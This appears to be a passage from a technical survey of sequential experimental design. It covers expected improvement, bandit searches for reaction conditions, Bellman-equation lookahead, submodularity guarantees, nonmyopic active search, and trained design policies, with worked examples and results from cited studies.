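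EI = (μ − b) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), with z = (μ − b) / σ

where μ and σ are the recipe's predicted yield and standard deviation, and b is the best yield so far. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z, and φ(z) is the height of the curve at z.

Suppose the best yield so far is 70. Recipe A has a predicted yield of 70 with a standard deviation of 2, and recipe B has a predicted yield of 65 with a standard deviation of 10. Recipe A has a 50% chance of beating 70, with an average gain of 1.6 points when it does. Recipe B has a 31% chance, with an average gain of 6.4 points when it does. Multiplying the chance by the gain gives an expected improvement of about 0.8 for A and 2.0 for B, so the optimiser tests B even though A has the higher predicted yield.

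| Rule | Recipe A | Recipe B | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted yield | 70 | 65 | A |
| UCB, with two standard deviations added | 74 | 85 | B |
| Thompson sampling, chance of being picked | 69% | 31% | A or B, at random |
| Expected improvement | 0.8 | 2.0 | B |

The Thompson figures assume that the two predictions are independent. The UCB choice depends on how many standard deviations the experimenter adds. If the experimenter added half a standard deviation instead of two, the bounds would be 71 and 70, and the next test would be A.

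Expected improvement counts only what the tested recipe might yield. The knowledge gradient counts any rise in the highest predicted yield across all recipes, and assumes that the laboratory may finally choose a recipe based on its prediction, without having made it. Suppose a small, rough test of recipe B has a typical error of 10 points and produces no usable batch. Its expected improvement is zero, because the test can't produce a better batch. Its knowledge gradient is about 1.0, half as much as for an exact test, because a good result could raise B's predicted yield above 70. If the rough test costs much less than half as much as the exact one, it is the better choice. The knowledge gradient would also pick the extra arm that Thompson sampling misses.

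Frazier reports that the knowledge gradient has only a small advantage when measurements are exact, but a substantial one when they are noisy or come from cheap substitutes for the real test. The method takes more computation because the program has to find the new best prediction for every result it simulates.

Both scores are optimal by construction when exactly one test remains. When more remain, they are myopic, because they look only one test ahead. An optimiser that uses them is a planner only in the weakest sense, though many laboratories may need nothing more. Chen and colleagues observe that many self-driving laboratories treat each experiment as a single, separate query, which makes their problem close to a bandit problem.

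### Reaction conditions that work for many molecules

Chemists usually optimise a reaction with one pair of starting materials and hope that the same conditions will suit others. In *Identifying general reaction conditions by bandit optimization*, Wang, Stevens and colleagues (2024) instead looked for the conditions with the best average result across many starting materials. Each arm was a choice of conditions, such as a catalyst or a combination of base and solvent. To pull an arm, they ran the reaction under those conditions with one of the possible pairs of starting materials.

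They first simulated the method on three published datasets for which they could work out the right answer. The baseline tested all conditions equally and then picked the one with the best average. Across 500 simulated runs on each dataset, a Bayesian version of UCB beat the baseline at finding the top conditions within 100 experiments, by 28, 31 and 8 percentage points. The gain was smallest on a dataset with only four sets of conditions, where the baseline was already more than 80% accurate.

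Wang and colleagues then ran 1,536 palladium-catalysed reactions of one type, testing 24 ligands (molecules that bind to the metal and alter how it behaves) on each of 64 pairs of starting materials. Results from a single pair could be misleading. Twelve ligands were best for at least one pair. One of them, triphenylphosphine, was best for several pairs but had an average yield of only 32% over all 64, compared with 46% for the best ligand overall. In simulations using these results, the bandit method picked one of the five best ligands 85% of the time after 200 experiments, compared with 71% for equal testing.

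In the second study, the algorithm chose experiments that nobody had yet run. The reaction joins an acid to an amine, and the researchers considered eight activators (reagents that prime the acid to react), four bases, three solvents and ten amines, which made 960 possible reactions. A UCB algorithm chose five experiments per round. After eight rounds, the team dropped the four activators that ranked lowest, then ran 16 more rounds to compare combinations of activator and base. In total, they ran 120 reactions, or 12.5% of those possible.

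To check the algorithm's answer, the team ran the other 840 experiments. The algorithm had found nine of the ten best combinations and put the top four in the right order. The one it missed is among the combinations chemists use most often. Its activator had performed poorly with other bases and was among the four the team dropped, so the algorithm did not rank that combination. The best combination used an activator that chemists seldom choose.

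The third study covered 36 sets of conditions and 25 pairs of starting materials. After running 90 of the 900 possible reactions, the team tested the conditions with the highest average yield on 11 pairs that the algorithm had never sampled. The average yield was 19%, compared with 12% and 9% for two standard sets of conditions from the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb. The new conditions were clearly worse for only one pair.

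The researchers wanted to identify the best conditions, yet they used UCB algorithms, which aim for low cumulative regret. Their success fits Bubeck and colleagues' finding that such algorithms can beat testing every option equally often when budgets are small. But UCB has to try every condition at least once, and this version did not share information between similar conditions. Wang and colleagues consider it unsuitable for thousands of conditions, and say expert chemists must first cut the list to those that show some reactivity.

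### Comparisons with random choice and with chemists

In *RECOB*, Xie, Wan and Chen (2026) compared ten search methods on 14 tasks drawn from real experiments, including battery electrolytes, 3D-printing materials and catalysts for producing hydrogen. They trained models on the original measurements and used the models' predictions as the results of new experiments. In each run, every method received the same ten starting results and then chose 100 experiments one at a time. They repeated this 20 times for each task. To score a method, they took the gap between its best result and the best that any method had found, and divided it by the range between the best and worst results.

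Random choice fell short by 20% on average. Two versions of expected improvement with a Gaussian process fell short by about 7%, and UCB with a Gaussian process by 11.5%. HEBO, a more elaborate form of Bayesian optimisation, did best at 6.2%. But Gryffin, another Bayesian method, fell short by 17.8%, so Bayesian optimisation doesn't guarantee a large gain over random choice.

The simulated experiments had no measurement noise. The exact ranking depended on how Xie and colleagues ran the comparison. When they allowed only recipes with recorded measurements and limited each run to 60 experiments, UCB came first and HEBO dropped to sixth, while random choice stayed among the bottom three.

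Expert chemists are harder to outperform than random choice, because they have knowledge that a general-purpose optimiser lacks. Abigail Doyle's group, which also led the bandit study, built a computer game in which players look for the best of 1,728 sets of reaction conditions. According to *Synergizing chemical and AI communities for advancing laboratories of the future* (2025), human experts picked better conditions in the first round, but the optimiser's average overtook theirs within three simulated workdays. An optimiser's advantage can be modest on easier problems. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (2025) describes a contest with only one temperature to adjust, in which experts needed 13 or 14 trials to find the optimum, while the optimiser needed ten when given a suitable acquisition function and settings.

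*Highly parallel optimisation of chemical reactions through automation and machine intelligence* (Sin, Chau and colleagues, 2025) compared Minerva, the team's Bayesian optimisation program, with chemists on a real reaction at the drug company Roche. The goal was to join two molecules using nickel, which is cheaper than the usual palladium but harder to work with. There were 88,000 possible sets of conditions, and automated equipment ran the reactions on plates of 96. Two plates that chemists designed produced no successful conditions, while Minerva found conditions with a yield of 76% and a selectivity of 92%, meaning that few unwanted products formed. This was one difficult reaction, so it doesn't show how often an optimiser would beat chemists. The team also used Minerva on two syntheses of drug ingredients and found several sets of conditions for each with yield and selectivity above 95%.

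Minerva depended on chemists too. They chose the ligands, solvents and temperatures that made up the 88,000 conditions, and the software removed impractical or dangerous combinations, such as temperatures above a solvent's boiling point. The chemists also set yield and selectivity as the objectives. After each plate, they could adjust the balance between exploring and exploiting, and they decided whether to run another. Sin and colleagues say that chemists usually stop when the results level off or the budget runs out. The program only ranks the conditions it is given, so it cannot add a ligand to the list or order another plate.

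## When looking several experiments ahead beats choosing the best next one

When several experiments remain, the best choice depends partly on what each result would make possible afterwards. Expected improvement and the knowledge gradient don't account for this. Dynamic programming, which the mathematician Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s, calculates the best choice exactly.

### Working backwards from the last experiment

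The calculation begins at the end of the campaign. Once the experiments have run out, a state s (the posterior, plus physical facts such as the number of mice left) is worth V(s), the final value from the formula for U. With one experiment left, the program takes each state that might arise and finds the design with the highest average of immediate reward plus final value. It then has what it needs to choose well with two experiments left, and so on back to the start:

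J₀(s) = V(s)

Jₖ(s) = max_d E_y[ r(s, d, y) + Jₖ₋₁(s′) ]

Here Jₖ(s) is the highest expected reward from state s with k experiments left, d is the design, y is its outcome, r is the immediate reward, and s′ is the next state. Engineers call this a Bellman equation.

A made-up problem shows how looking ahead can help. Two samples each contain either the left-handed or the right-handed form of a molecule, and all four combinations are equally likely. The goal is only to find out whether the samples differ, using at most two experiments. One kind of experiment identifies the form in a single sample without error. The other is a quick comparison of the two samples, which gives the wrong answer 30% of the time, independently on each run.

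Identifying one sample gives no information about whether the two differ, because the other is still equally likely to match it or not. The comparison gives 0.12 bits, so a greedy program runs it first. Identifying one sample would still give no information after that, so the program repeats the comparison and finishes with about 0.22 bits in total. Its best guess is then right 70% of the time, the same as after one comparison.

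The Bellman equation adds the value of the best second experiment to the value of the first:

| First experiment | Immediate gain (bits) | Best second experiment | Further gain (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify either sample | 0 | Identify the other | 1 | 1 |
| Compare the samples | 0.12 | Compare them again | 0.10 | 0.22 |

A program that looks two steps ahead therefore identifies both samples and gets the answer with certainty.

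If the laboratory instead wants to know which form is in each sample, the experiments are the same, but identifying one sample now gains a full bit immediately. The greedy program identifies both samples and gains two bits. The results also show whether the samples differ, which the program could not reliably work out when that was its only question. Scoring experiments only by the quantity of interest can avoid wasted effort, but in this example it makes a greedy program do worse.

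### What batch and greedy designs leave out

Huan and Marzouk obtain both simpler kinds of design by restricting the full problem. Greedy design drops the term Jₖ₋₁(s′) and, with it, the final value V, so a greedy learner has to count its information gain one experiment at a time, as part of r.

Solving the Bellman equation involves alternating between choosing a design and averaging over its outcomes. Making a fixed plan involves choosing all the designs first and then averaging over all the outcomes together. Unlike greedy design, a fixed plan can coordinate several experiments, but it can't adapt to unexpected results.

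Solving the full equation becomes impractical after only a few experiments. With 100 designs and ten possible outcomes, each experiment has 1,000 branches, so five experiments have 10^15. A computer that evaluated a million branches a second would need about 32 years. Huan and Marzouk instead approximate J with a simple formula that they fit to simulated campaigns. The program looks one experiment ahead and uses the formula to estimate the value of later experiments. The computation then grows in proportion to the number of experiments, although errors in the formula can build up from one stage to the next.

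One test of the method simulates a chemical leak. A vehicle that moves along a line measures the concentration twice to locate the source. Its reward is the information it gains minus penalties for operating and moving, and the penalty for moving grows with the square of the distance. The vehicle starts to the right of where the source probably is. The air is calm for the first measurement, and then a wind blows the plume to the right, past the vehicle's starting point.

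Greedy design usually sent the vehicle left towards the plume, then right to chase it. The planned policy usually sent it right from the start, so that it would be in a good position when the plume arrived. Over 1,000 simulated runs, the average reward was 0.15 for the planned policy and 0.07 for greedy design, each with a standard error of 0.02.

Because a fixed plan can also allow for a predictable wind, a second test made feedback more valuable. The vehicle now carried a precise sensor, but could use it only if the variance of the source's estimated location, initially 4, had fallen below 3. The best fixed plan sent the vehicle right, as before. The planned policy sent it left, despite a larger penalty, to get a first measurement that might lower the variance enough. The variance fell below 3 in about 55% of runs, compared with 8% for the fixed plan, which raised the average reward from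 0.15 to 0.26. In the planned policy's other runs, the average reward was about zero.

Both tests favour planning, because Huan and Marzouk designed them to bring out its advantages and because the simulated world followed the same model that the policy planned with.

### When greedy choice has a guarantee

Greedy choice does well when experiments have diminishing returns. *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) gives the example of placing sensors to cover an area. An extra sensor covers more new ground when few are in place than when many are. Mathematicians call a score with this property submodular.

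With such a score, a greedy program can lose only a limited amount. Suppose it is placing k sensors, and its coverage so far falls short of what the best possible set of k would achieve. Adding that whole set to the sensors already in place would close the gap. Because of diminishing returns, the separate gains from those k sensors add up to at least their joint gain, so at least one of them would close at least 1/k of the gap. The greedy program picks the sensor with the largest gain, so its next choice must do at least as well.

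With five sensors, each choice leaves at most 80% of the remaining gap to the best possible score, and all five leave at most 33% of the original gap. As the number of sensors grows, this limit rises towards 1/e, or about 37%, where e is the base of natural logarithms. A greedy program therefore achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score. George Nemhauser and colleagues proved this in 1978 for sets chosen without feedback. The proof also requires that adding a sensor never lowers the score.

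Golovin and Krause extended the guarantee to experiments chosen one after another. They call the condition it needs adaptive submodularity. Fujii and Sakaue (2019), in *Beyond Adaptive Submodularity*, write it as

Δ(v | ψ) ≥ Δ(v | ψ′)

where Δ(v | ψ) is the average gain from experiment v after the results ψ, and ψ′ contains the same results plus any others. The expected value of an experiment must never rise, whatever the extra results turn out to be. If it also never falls below zero, the greedy policy achieves at least 63% of the expected score of the best policy, even one that plans for every possible result.

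Under standard assumptions about computation, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than this 63% in general. (Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.) The 63% is only a minimum, and a greedy policy may do much better on a particular problem.

One adaptively submodular score is the total probability of the hypotheses that a series of noiseless tests has ruled out. But Golovin and Krause show that when a score lacks this property, even approximating the best policy can be extremely hard.

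### Why information gain does not always qualify

Information gain violates the condition in the two-sample problem. Identifying the second sample provides no information at first, but it provides a full bit once the laboratory has identified the first sample.

It can also break the condition when repeated tests have independent errors. For the chemist who strongly favoured theory A, a surprising positive result raises the expected gain from repeating the test from 0.21 bits to 0.53.

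A weaker guarantee holds if the results are independent once the true answer is known. Information gain, averaged over results, then does have diminishing returns. *BALAR* (2026), which describes a system that chooses questions to ask users, proves that under this assumption its greedy choices gain at least 63% as much information as the best fixed set of questions. This is a weaker standard of comparison than Golovin and Krause's, because a policy that adapts its questions to the answers could do better than any fixed set.

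The assumption also explains why changing the question helped with the two samples. If the laboratory knew only that the samples differ, it could identify one and infer the other, so the results would be dependent. Once it knew the form in each sample, neither identification would add anything.

Noise can cause further trouble if it is persistent, meaning that repeating a test gives the same error. *Sequential Information Maximization* (2015) proves that greedy information gain can still be close to the best possible if separability is high enough, which roughly means that the noise doesn't make different true results look too much alike. In some problems where separability is too low, the greedy policy fails to select informative tests.

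A laboratory may care more about how many tests it needs to reach an answer. *Performance Bounds for Active Binary Testing with Information Maximization* (Chattopadhyay, Haeffele and colleagues, 2024) studies this for tests with two possible results. Finding the best sequence of tests is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. In a problem that Donald Loveland constructed in 1985, the greedy strategy needs at least N/16 times as many tests as the best strategy to identify one of N possibilities, or 100 times as many when N is 1,600.

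Chattopadhyay and colleagues show that this can't happen if there is always a test that splits the remaining probability fairly evenly. Suppose that at every step some test has a chance of a positive result within δ of one half. If the tests are noiseless and depend only on the answer, the greedy strategy needs on average at most

H(Y) / h(½ + δ)

tests, where H(Y) is the entropy of the answer and h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. No strategy can need fewer than H(Y) tests on average. Even if δ is 0.4, so that a test might have only a 10% chance of a positive result, the greedy strategy needs at most about 2.1 times this minimum.

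δ was 0.22 in a dataset of bird images and 0.17 in one of other animals. By the formula, the greedy strategy would be within about 17% and 9% of the minimum, respectively. If tests are wrong with probability ε, the divisor falls to h(½ + δ) − h(ε), which weakens the guarantee.

The bound doesn't apply to the original two-sample question, because the result of identifying one sample doesn't depend on whether the two differ. Fujii and Sakaue measure how far a problem is from adaptive submodularity with a ratio γ between 0 and 1, and prove that the greedy policy achieves at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best score. This gives the usual 63% when γ is 1 and about 39% when γ is one half. In the two-sample problem γ is zero, so this bound is zero. The greedy policy still did well compared with standard rules of thumb in their experiments on problems that lack adaptive submodularity.

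### Long campaigns can make up for a lack of planning

Greedy choice can eventually find the right mixture of experiments even if it never considers combinations of them. *Globally-Optimal Greedy Experiment Selection for Active Sequential Estimation* (Li and Zhao, 2024) gives the example of an educational test of two skills. One type of question tests the first skill, another tests the second, and a third tests both. An examiner who used only one type could never estimate both skills accurately, and the best mixture depends on the test-taker's skill levels, which are unknown.

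Li and Zhao study rules that pick the experiment with the best immediate effect on a score based on Fisher information. They prove that such rules find the best proportions of experiments in the long run and, with a suitable score, achieve the smallest possible average squared error. The rules don't need separate exploration, because if the program neglects an experiment that the estimate depends on, that experiment's score rises until the program picks it. They do need a few initial experiments that together provide information about every unknown quantity.

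Mu, Liang and Syrgkanis (2018), in *Dynamic Information Acquisition from Multiple Sources*, reach a similar conclusion for correlated sources whose errors follow a bell curve. If the final decision depends linearly on the unknown quantities, choosing the best next source each time is optimal after enough time.

These results are less reassuring for a laboratory that can run only five experiments, because it may make only the early choices, where planning could matter most.

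### Substitutes and complements

In *Informational Substitutes*, Chen and Waggoner (2017) describe the same problem in terms borrowed from economics. Two pieces of information are substitutes if having one makes the other less valuable, and complements if having one makes the other more valuable. Chen and Waggoner measure value by how much the information improves a particular decision.

Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella might check a barometer or look for clouds. These observations are substitutes, because each adds less information once she has the other. The temperature and the dew point (the temperature at which moisture in the air would condense) tend to be complements, because neither is much use for predicting rain by itself, but rain is likely when the two are close together.

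For substitutes, Chen and Waggoner show that efficient algorithms can achieve at least 63% of the best value, even when each choice depends on earlier results. For complements, an algorithm must evaluate exponentially many combinations to guarantee any fixed fraction of the best value. This holds even if the pieces of information are independent fair coin flips, like the forms in the two samples.

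Looking a few steps ahead may not help with complementary experiments. Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether the number of left-handed samples in a set of ten is odd. It learns nothing about the answer until it has identified all ten. A program with a horizon of nine experiments would therefore assign no more value to starting than a greedy program would.

Chen and Waggoner also asked whether any non-trivial pieces of information are substitutes for every decision, and their answer was largely negative. Whether an experimenter needs to plan therefore depends on the question they want to answer as well as the instruments they have.

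### Searching for as many hits as possible

Drug companies often want many active compounds to develop further. Finding them is an example of active search, in which a laboratory has a fixed list of candidates, doesn't know which few are hits, and tries to find as many hits as it can with a limited number of tests. The Bellman equation for this problem adds the chance that the next test is a hit to the number of hits expected from the best use of the remaining tests.

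Active search generally lacks adaptive submodularity, because finding one hit makes similar compounds more promising. Planning several tests ahead also takes a lot of computation. With 100,000 compounds and two possible results per test, looking three tests ahead involves about 8 × 10^15 branches. Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues (2018) say in *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery* that exact lookahead is typically limited to three steps at most, even with shortcuts.

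They also prove that no policy that runs in polynomial time can guarantee any constant fraction, however small, of the hits that the best policy would find. The proof assumes that the policy can use its model only to get the probability that a given candidate is a hit after a given set of results.

The proof uses a problem in which the results of testing a small secret set of candidates reveal the location of a large group of hits, called the treasure. A policy with unlimited computing time can work out which candidates belong to the secret set, test them and go straight to the treasure. A faster policy has almost no chance of learning anything about the secret set, or of finding the treasure without that information. As a rough illustration, there are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to choose ten candidates from 1,000, far too many to search through.

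In *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery*, Nguyen and Garnett (2023) show that rewarding variety doesn't remove the difficulty. They made each new hit of a given type worth less than the last, but the same kind of construction still ruled out any guarantee, because a result can raise the value of other tests by revealing where to look.

Both theorems concern the worst case. Real compounds don't usually hide their activity in a code, and chemists rely on similar compounds behaving similarly.

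### Planning for the remaining budget

Jiang and colleagues developed a practical method called efficient nonmyopic search, or ENS. For each candidate, it asks how many hits the laboratory would expect if it tested that candidate now and then spent all its remaining tests in a single batch. The best batch is easy to find, because it consists of the candidates with the highest probabilities of being hits. The score is

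chance of a hit now + average over the result of [sum of the highest remaining probabilities]

where the sum includes as many candidates as there are tests left. The laboratory doesn't actually run the batch. It performs one test, updates its probabilities and calculates the scores again.

Suppose a laboratory can choose between two large groups of compounds. Compounds in a familiar group each have an independent 40% chance of being active. In a new family there is a 20% chance that every compound is active and an 80% chance that none is. A greedy program would always choose the familiar group. ENS gives these scores:

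| Tests left | Familiar compound first | New compound first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 4.00 | 4.88 |

With three or more tests left, ENS tries the new family, because there is still time to benefit from a success. With one or two left, it chooses the familiar group. A program that always looks exactly two tests ahead would never try the new family, even with ten tests left, because it would always compare 0.80 with 0.72. ENS matches the best policy for the last two tests, but before that the imaginary batch is an approximation, because it doesn't account for learning from later results.

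ENS is a planner in the sense that it looks several steps ahead, but it can only choose the next compound from a list, and it takes the number of remaining tests as given.

Jiang and colleagues tested ENS on recorded data, so the program looked up results instead of running new experiments. One dataset had 118,678 alloys, about 4% of which can form metallic glass, a tough and wear-resistant material. The drug data consisted of 120 searches, each with 200 to 1,488 active compounds among 100,000 presumed inactive ones. The researchers ran the drug searches with each of two ways of describing molecules, ECFP4 and GpiDAPH3. The table shows the average number of hits.

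| Search | Tests | Greedy | Two-step lookahead | ENS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metallic glass | 100 | 90.8 | 91.0 | 94.5 |
| Metallic glass | 900 | 798 | 802 | 815 |
| Drugs, ECFP4 | 500 | 289 | 297 | 303 |
| Drugs, GpiDAPH3 | 500 | 255 | 261 | 276 |

ENS found 2% to 8% more hits than greedy search, a modest gain that required no extra tests. All three methods did far better than a program that learned from a random 5% of the database and then tested the 500 most promising compounds. That program found 189 and 134 hits with the two descriptions.

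ENS also changed its behaviour to suit the budget. In the alloy search, the version planning for 900 tests had found 89.0 hits after the first 100, slightly fewer than greedy search. It was still exploring, and overtook greedy search later. A laboratory that stopped the search early would have spent tests on exploration without getting the benefit.

Planning made a larger difference when the laboratory tested compounds in batches. On ten of the drug searches, greedy search found an average of 270 hits when choosing one compound at a time, and ENS found 295. In batches of 100, greedy search found 208 and a batch version of ENS found 264, a gain of 27%. A greedy batch consists of the compounds that are individually most likely to be hits, and these may be very similar to one another. The batch version of ENS also accounts for what the whole batch will reveal.

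Running larger batches generally meant finding fewer hits. Jiang and colleagues prove that in some problems the loss from working in batches grows almost in proportion to the batch size. But ENS did slightly better in batches of five than one at a time. The researchers suggest that the batches made it explore a little more.

The number of hits can also be a poor measure of success. Nguyen and Garnett point out that screening for the highest hit rate tends to produce structurally similar compounds, which are less useful later in drug development. In a simple test with five groups of hits, ENS took too many from the group that was largest and easiest to find. Their own method gives less credit for each further hit in the same group. In their main results, a group with m hits is worth log(m + 1), so the first hit adds about 70 times as much as the hundredth.

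### When the model behind the plan is wrong

Jiang and colleagues warn that looking ahead depends heavily on having the right model and might do harm when the model is wrong. The example with two groups of compounds shows how. Suppose that the new compounds each have an independent 20% chance of being active, but the program still assumes that they are all active or all inactive. Every untested compound has the same initial chance of being a hit as before, but the new compounds' activities are no longer linked.

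A greedy program chooses the familiar group, where each test has a 40% chance of a hit, over the new family, where the chance is 20%. It finds an average of four hits in ten tests. ENS tries the new family first because it calculates that doing so will yield an average of 4.88 hits. If it stays there until its first miss and then uses the familiar group for the remaining tests, it finds an average of 3.75. Both programs rely on the model's estimates of the chance of a hit on the next test, which are correct, but ENS also relies on the model's prediction of what one result will reveal about the others, which is wrong.

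## Training a design policy before the experiments begin

Planning ahead takes computation, and with the methods described so far the laboratory has to wait for it between experiments. Long waits are impractical in some experiments. In an adaptive survey, for example, each question depends on the participant's earlier answers, and few people would sit through a long pause before the next one. The survey also runs many times with different people, so a program that plans afresh for each of them repeats much of the same work.

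The alternative is to do most of the computation once, in advance. Researchers train a neural network on simulated experiments until it can take the history so far and immediately output a good next design. They call this amortised design, because the computation used in training is spread over many later uses.

### Learning from simulated campaigns

Foster, Ivanova and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Design*, trained a network by repeating four steps:

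1. Draw a "true" answer from the prior, such as the positions of two hidden sources.
2. Let the network choose a design, simulate the outcome, add both to the history, and repeat until the campaign is over.
3. Score the whole campaign by how much its results reveal about the true answer.
4. Adjust the network slightly in the direction that raises the score, then start again with a new true answer.

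The score compares the true answer with a set of alternatives, also drawn from the prior:

score = log [ p(h | θ₀) / average of p(h | θ) over θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_L ]

Here h is the complete history, θ₀ is the true answer, and θ₁ to θ_L are the alternatives. Suppose there are 1,023 alternatives, so 1,024 candidates in total. If the results are equally probable under every candidate, the score is zero. If they are equally probable under half the candidates, including the true one, and impossible under the rest, the score is one bit. If only the true answer could have produced them, the score is ten bits.

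The score is almost the same as nested Monte Carlo, except that the average includes the true answer. As a result, it tends to underestimate the EIG instead of overestimating it. It also can't exceed log(L + 1), so a few extreme ratios can't dominate the training. The program never has to calculate a posterior, which is one of the slowest parts of the usual loop.

Because the score covers the whole campaign, training can favour a design that reveals little by itself but makes later experiments more useful.

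### Finding two hidden sources

In the main test, two hidden sources emit signals that weaken with the square of the distance. The experimenter tries to locate both sources by measuring the total signal at 30 places. The trained network starts by measuring in a spiral. When it finds a strong signal, it takes several measurements close together to locate the source precisely.

Foster and colleagues compared the network with random measurements, a fixed plan, and a greedy method that updated an approximate posterior after each measurement. They could not calculate the total EIG exactly, so the table gives lower and upper bounds.

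| Method | Lower bound (nats) | Upper bound (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Fixed plan | 8.8 | 8.9 |
| Greedy | 8.8 | 9.1 |
| Trained policy | 10.9 | 12.4 |

The lower bound on the trained policy's information gain was about 1.9 nats above the greedy method's upper bound, so the policy narrowed the possibilities roughly six times further. It chose all 30 designs in 0.05 seconds, not counting training, while the greedy method needed about two and a half hours.

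Looking ahead doesn't account for all of this advantage. The greedy method did no better than a fixed plan, and Foster and colleagues suggest that its approximate posteriors may have been poor. They therefore tested a problem with one source on a line and only two measurements, which is small enough to calculate the best greedy choice exactly.

The greedy method measures first at the centre of the prior. The signal depends only on distance, so this measurement suggests how far away the source is but not on which side. The method then has to pick a side at random. The trained policy measures first at about −0.4, slightly left of the centre. The source is then more likely to be on the right, so the policy takes its second measurement there. Its first measurement is less informative than the greedy method's, but its two measurements together are more informative than the greedy method's two.

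The gains were smaller in a simulated epidemic with only four observations, where the policy's EIG was 2.11, compared with 2.02 for a fixed plan.

### Discrete designs and black-box simulators

Deep Adaptive Design calculates how a slight change to each design would alter the score, so the designs have to vary continuously, like a position or a temperature. It also has to calculate the probability of any outcome under any candidate answer. This is impossible with many scientific simulators, which can generate outcomes but have no usable formula for the outcomes' probabilities. Statisticians say that such models have an implicit likelihood.

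Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, can relax these requirements. *Performance Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Sequential Experimental Design* (Barlas and Salako, 2025) describes a version that Tom Blau and colleagues introduced in 2022. Each simulated campaign has a hidden true answer, and each design is an action. The reward for an experiment is how much it raises the campaign's score, so the rewards add up to the same total as before. The program learns to estimate the total future reward from each design and adjusts its policy to favour designs with high estimates. The method doesn't require calculating how a slight change to a design would affect the outcome, so the program can choose from a list of separate options, such as catalysts.

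Blau's version still has to calculate the probabilities of outcomes. *Policy-Based Bayesian Experimental Design for Non-Differentiable Implicit Models* (2022) removes this requirement too, and needs only a simulator that returns an outcome for each design. On three test problems, it performed nearly as well as methods that need more information about the model.

Shen, Dong and Huan (2023), in *Variational Sequential Optimal Experimental Design using Reinforcement Learning*, also handle implicit likelihoods. They train one network to choose designs, another to predict future rewards, and an approximation of the posterior. The simulator knows the true answer, so the program can base the reward on how much probability the approximate posterior gives to it:

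reward = log [ approximate posterior probability of the truth / prior probability of the truth ]

If a campaign raises the probability of the true theory from 25% to 100%, the reward is two bits. Shen and colleagues prove that the average reward never exceeds the true expected information gain (EIG), so a poor approximation can't make a policy look better than it is.

The experimenter can also choose whether the policy should help identify which of several models is right, estimate a model's parameters or improve a prediction, and can combine these aims by giving each a weight.

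### Copying an expensive planner

A network can also learn by imitating a planner. Efficient nonmyopic search (ENS), the method for finding as many hits as possible, becomes slow with millions of candidates. *Amortized nonmyopic active search via deep imitation learning* (Nguyen, Sarkar and Garnett, 2024) trains a small network to make the same choices as ENS.

A network trained only on searches run by ENS would not learn how to recover from its own mistakes. The researchers therefore let the network run searches itself, recorded what ENS would have chosen at each point, and added those choices to the training data. They did this on small artificial problems, where ENS is fast, and then used the network on much larger real ones. The table shows the average number of hits in 100 tests.

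| Search | Greedy | ENS | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease hotspots | 48.2 | 57.7 | 57.3 |
| Clothing images | 51.7 | 88.2 | 85.7 |
| Metallic glass | 88.8 | 91.1 | 89.9 |
| Drugs, 100,000 molecules | 80.7 | 86.8 | 85.3 |
| Drugs, 6.7 million molecules | 36.9 | too slow | 39.8 |

The network found nearly as many hits as ENS in every search that ENS could complete. In the largest search, the network took about 37 minutes to choose each molecule. Nguyen and colleagues estimate that ENS would have taken about ten hours.

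The network also learned to consider how many tests were left. In one demonstration, it could choose from a group of ten candidates that each had a 90% chance of being a hit, or from larger groups with lower chances. It chose the small group when it had ten tests left and explored the larger ones when it had more. The number of tests left was one of its inputs, and it had learned from ENS how that number should affect the choice, so it could do this without simulating any future tests.

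### Planning in training and planning at run time

The trained Deep Adaptive Design network runs no search when it chooses an experiment. It doesn't predict the results of different designs or compare them, so it is not a planner.

But the training did make such comparisons. It ran simulated campaigns and repeatedly adjusted the network towards choices that led to more information by the end of a campaign. By Sutton and Barto's broad definition, this training was planning, done before the experiments began.

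The network takes its first measurement at −0.4 because that makes the second measurement more useful. Someone who examined only the network's calculations during the experiment could miss this, because they would find no search and nothing that represented the second measurement when the network chose the first. A system can therefore act with foresight without looking ahead at run time.

A trained policy's foresight depends on what its training covered. Training favours policies that do well on average in simulated campaigns that use a particular prior, number of experiments and set of allowed designs. If one of these changes, a planner that runs during the experiments can recalculate, but a fixed policy can respond only in the ways its training prepared it to.

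### When conditions differ from the training

Barlas and Salako tested how well policies perform under such changes. They trained policies to find two hidden objects with 30 measurements, then used them to look for one to five objects. The table shows the results for the training algorithm that Blau and colleagues used.

| Number of objects | Random (nats) | Trained policy (nats) | Advantage (nats) |
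|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 6.3 | 1.2 |
| 2 (as in training) | 7.4 | 11.7 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 8.8 | 11.9 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 9.7 | 11.5 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 10.3 | 11.1 | 0.7 |

The policy always did better than random measurement, but its advantage was largest under the conditions it was trained for. The study didn't include policies trained on other numbers of objects, so some of the decline in advantage under other conditions may have a different cause, such as five objects being harder to find efficiently. The choice of training algorithm made some difference. With five objects, the policy trained with the best algorithm had an advantage of 1.1 nats, but took about 30 hours to train instead of 13.

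Another change barely affected the trained policy's advantage. In a simulated study of preferences, a person rates how much they prefer one basket of goods to another, and the experimenter chooses the baskets to learn how the person values the goods. Barlas and Salako doubled one parameter of the model that generates the ratings. Every method's score fell, but the trained policy's advantage over random choice stayed at about 2.6 nats.

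Extra information can harm a trained policy more than a changed model can. In *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave trained policies data from five earlier participants in a similar preference study. Although these participants had similar preferences, the score of Deep Adaptive Design fell from 11.5 to 5.2, and that of a policy trained by reinforcement learning fell from 14.3 to 2.6. Both ended up below the 9.1 scored by choosing baskets at random. The researchers had added the earlier data to the current participant's history, and the policies had not learned to handle this combination.

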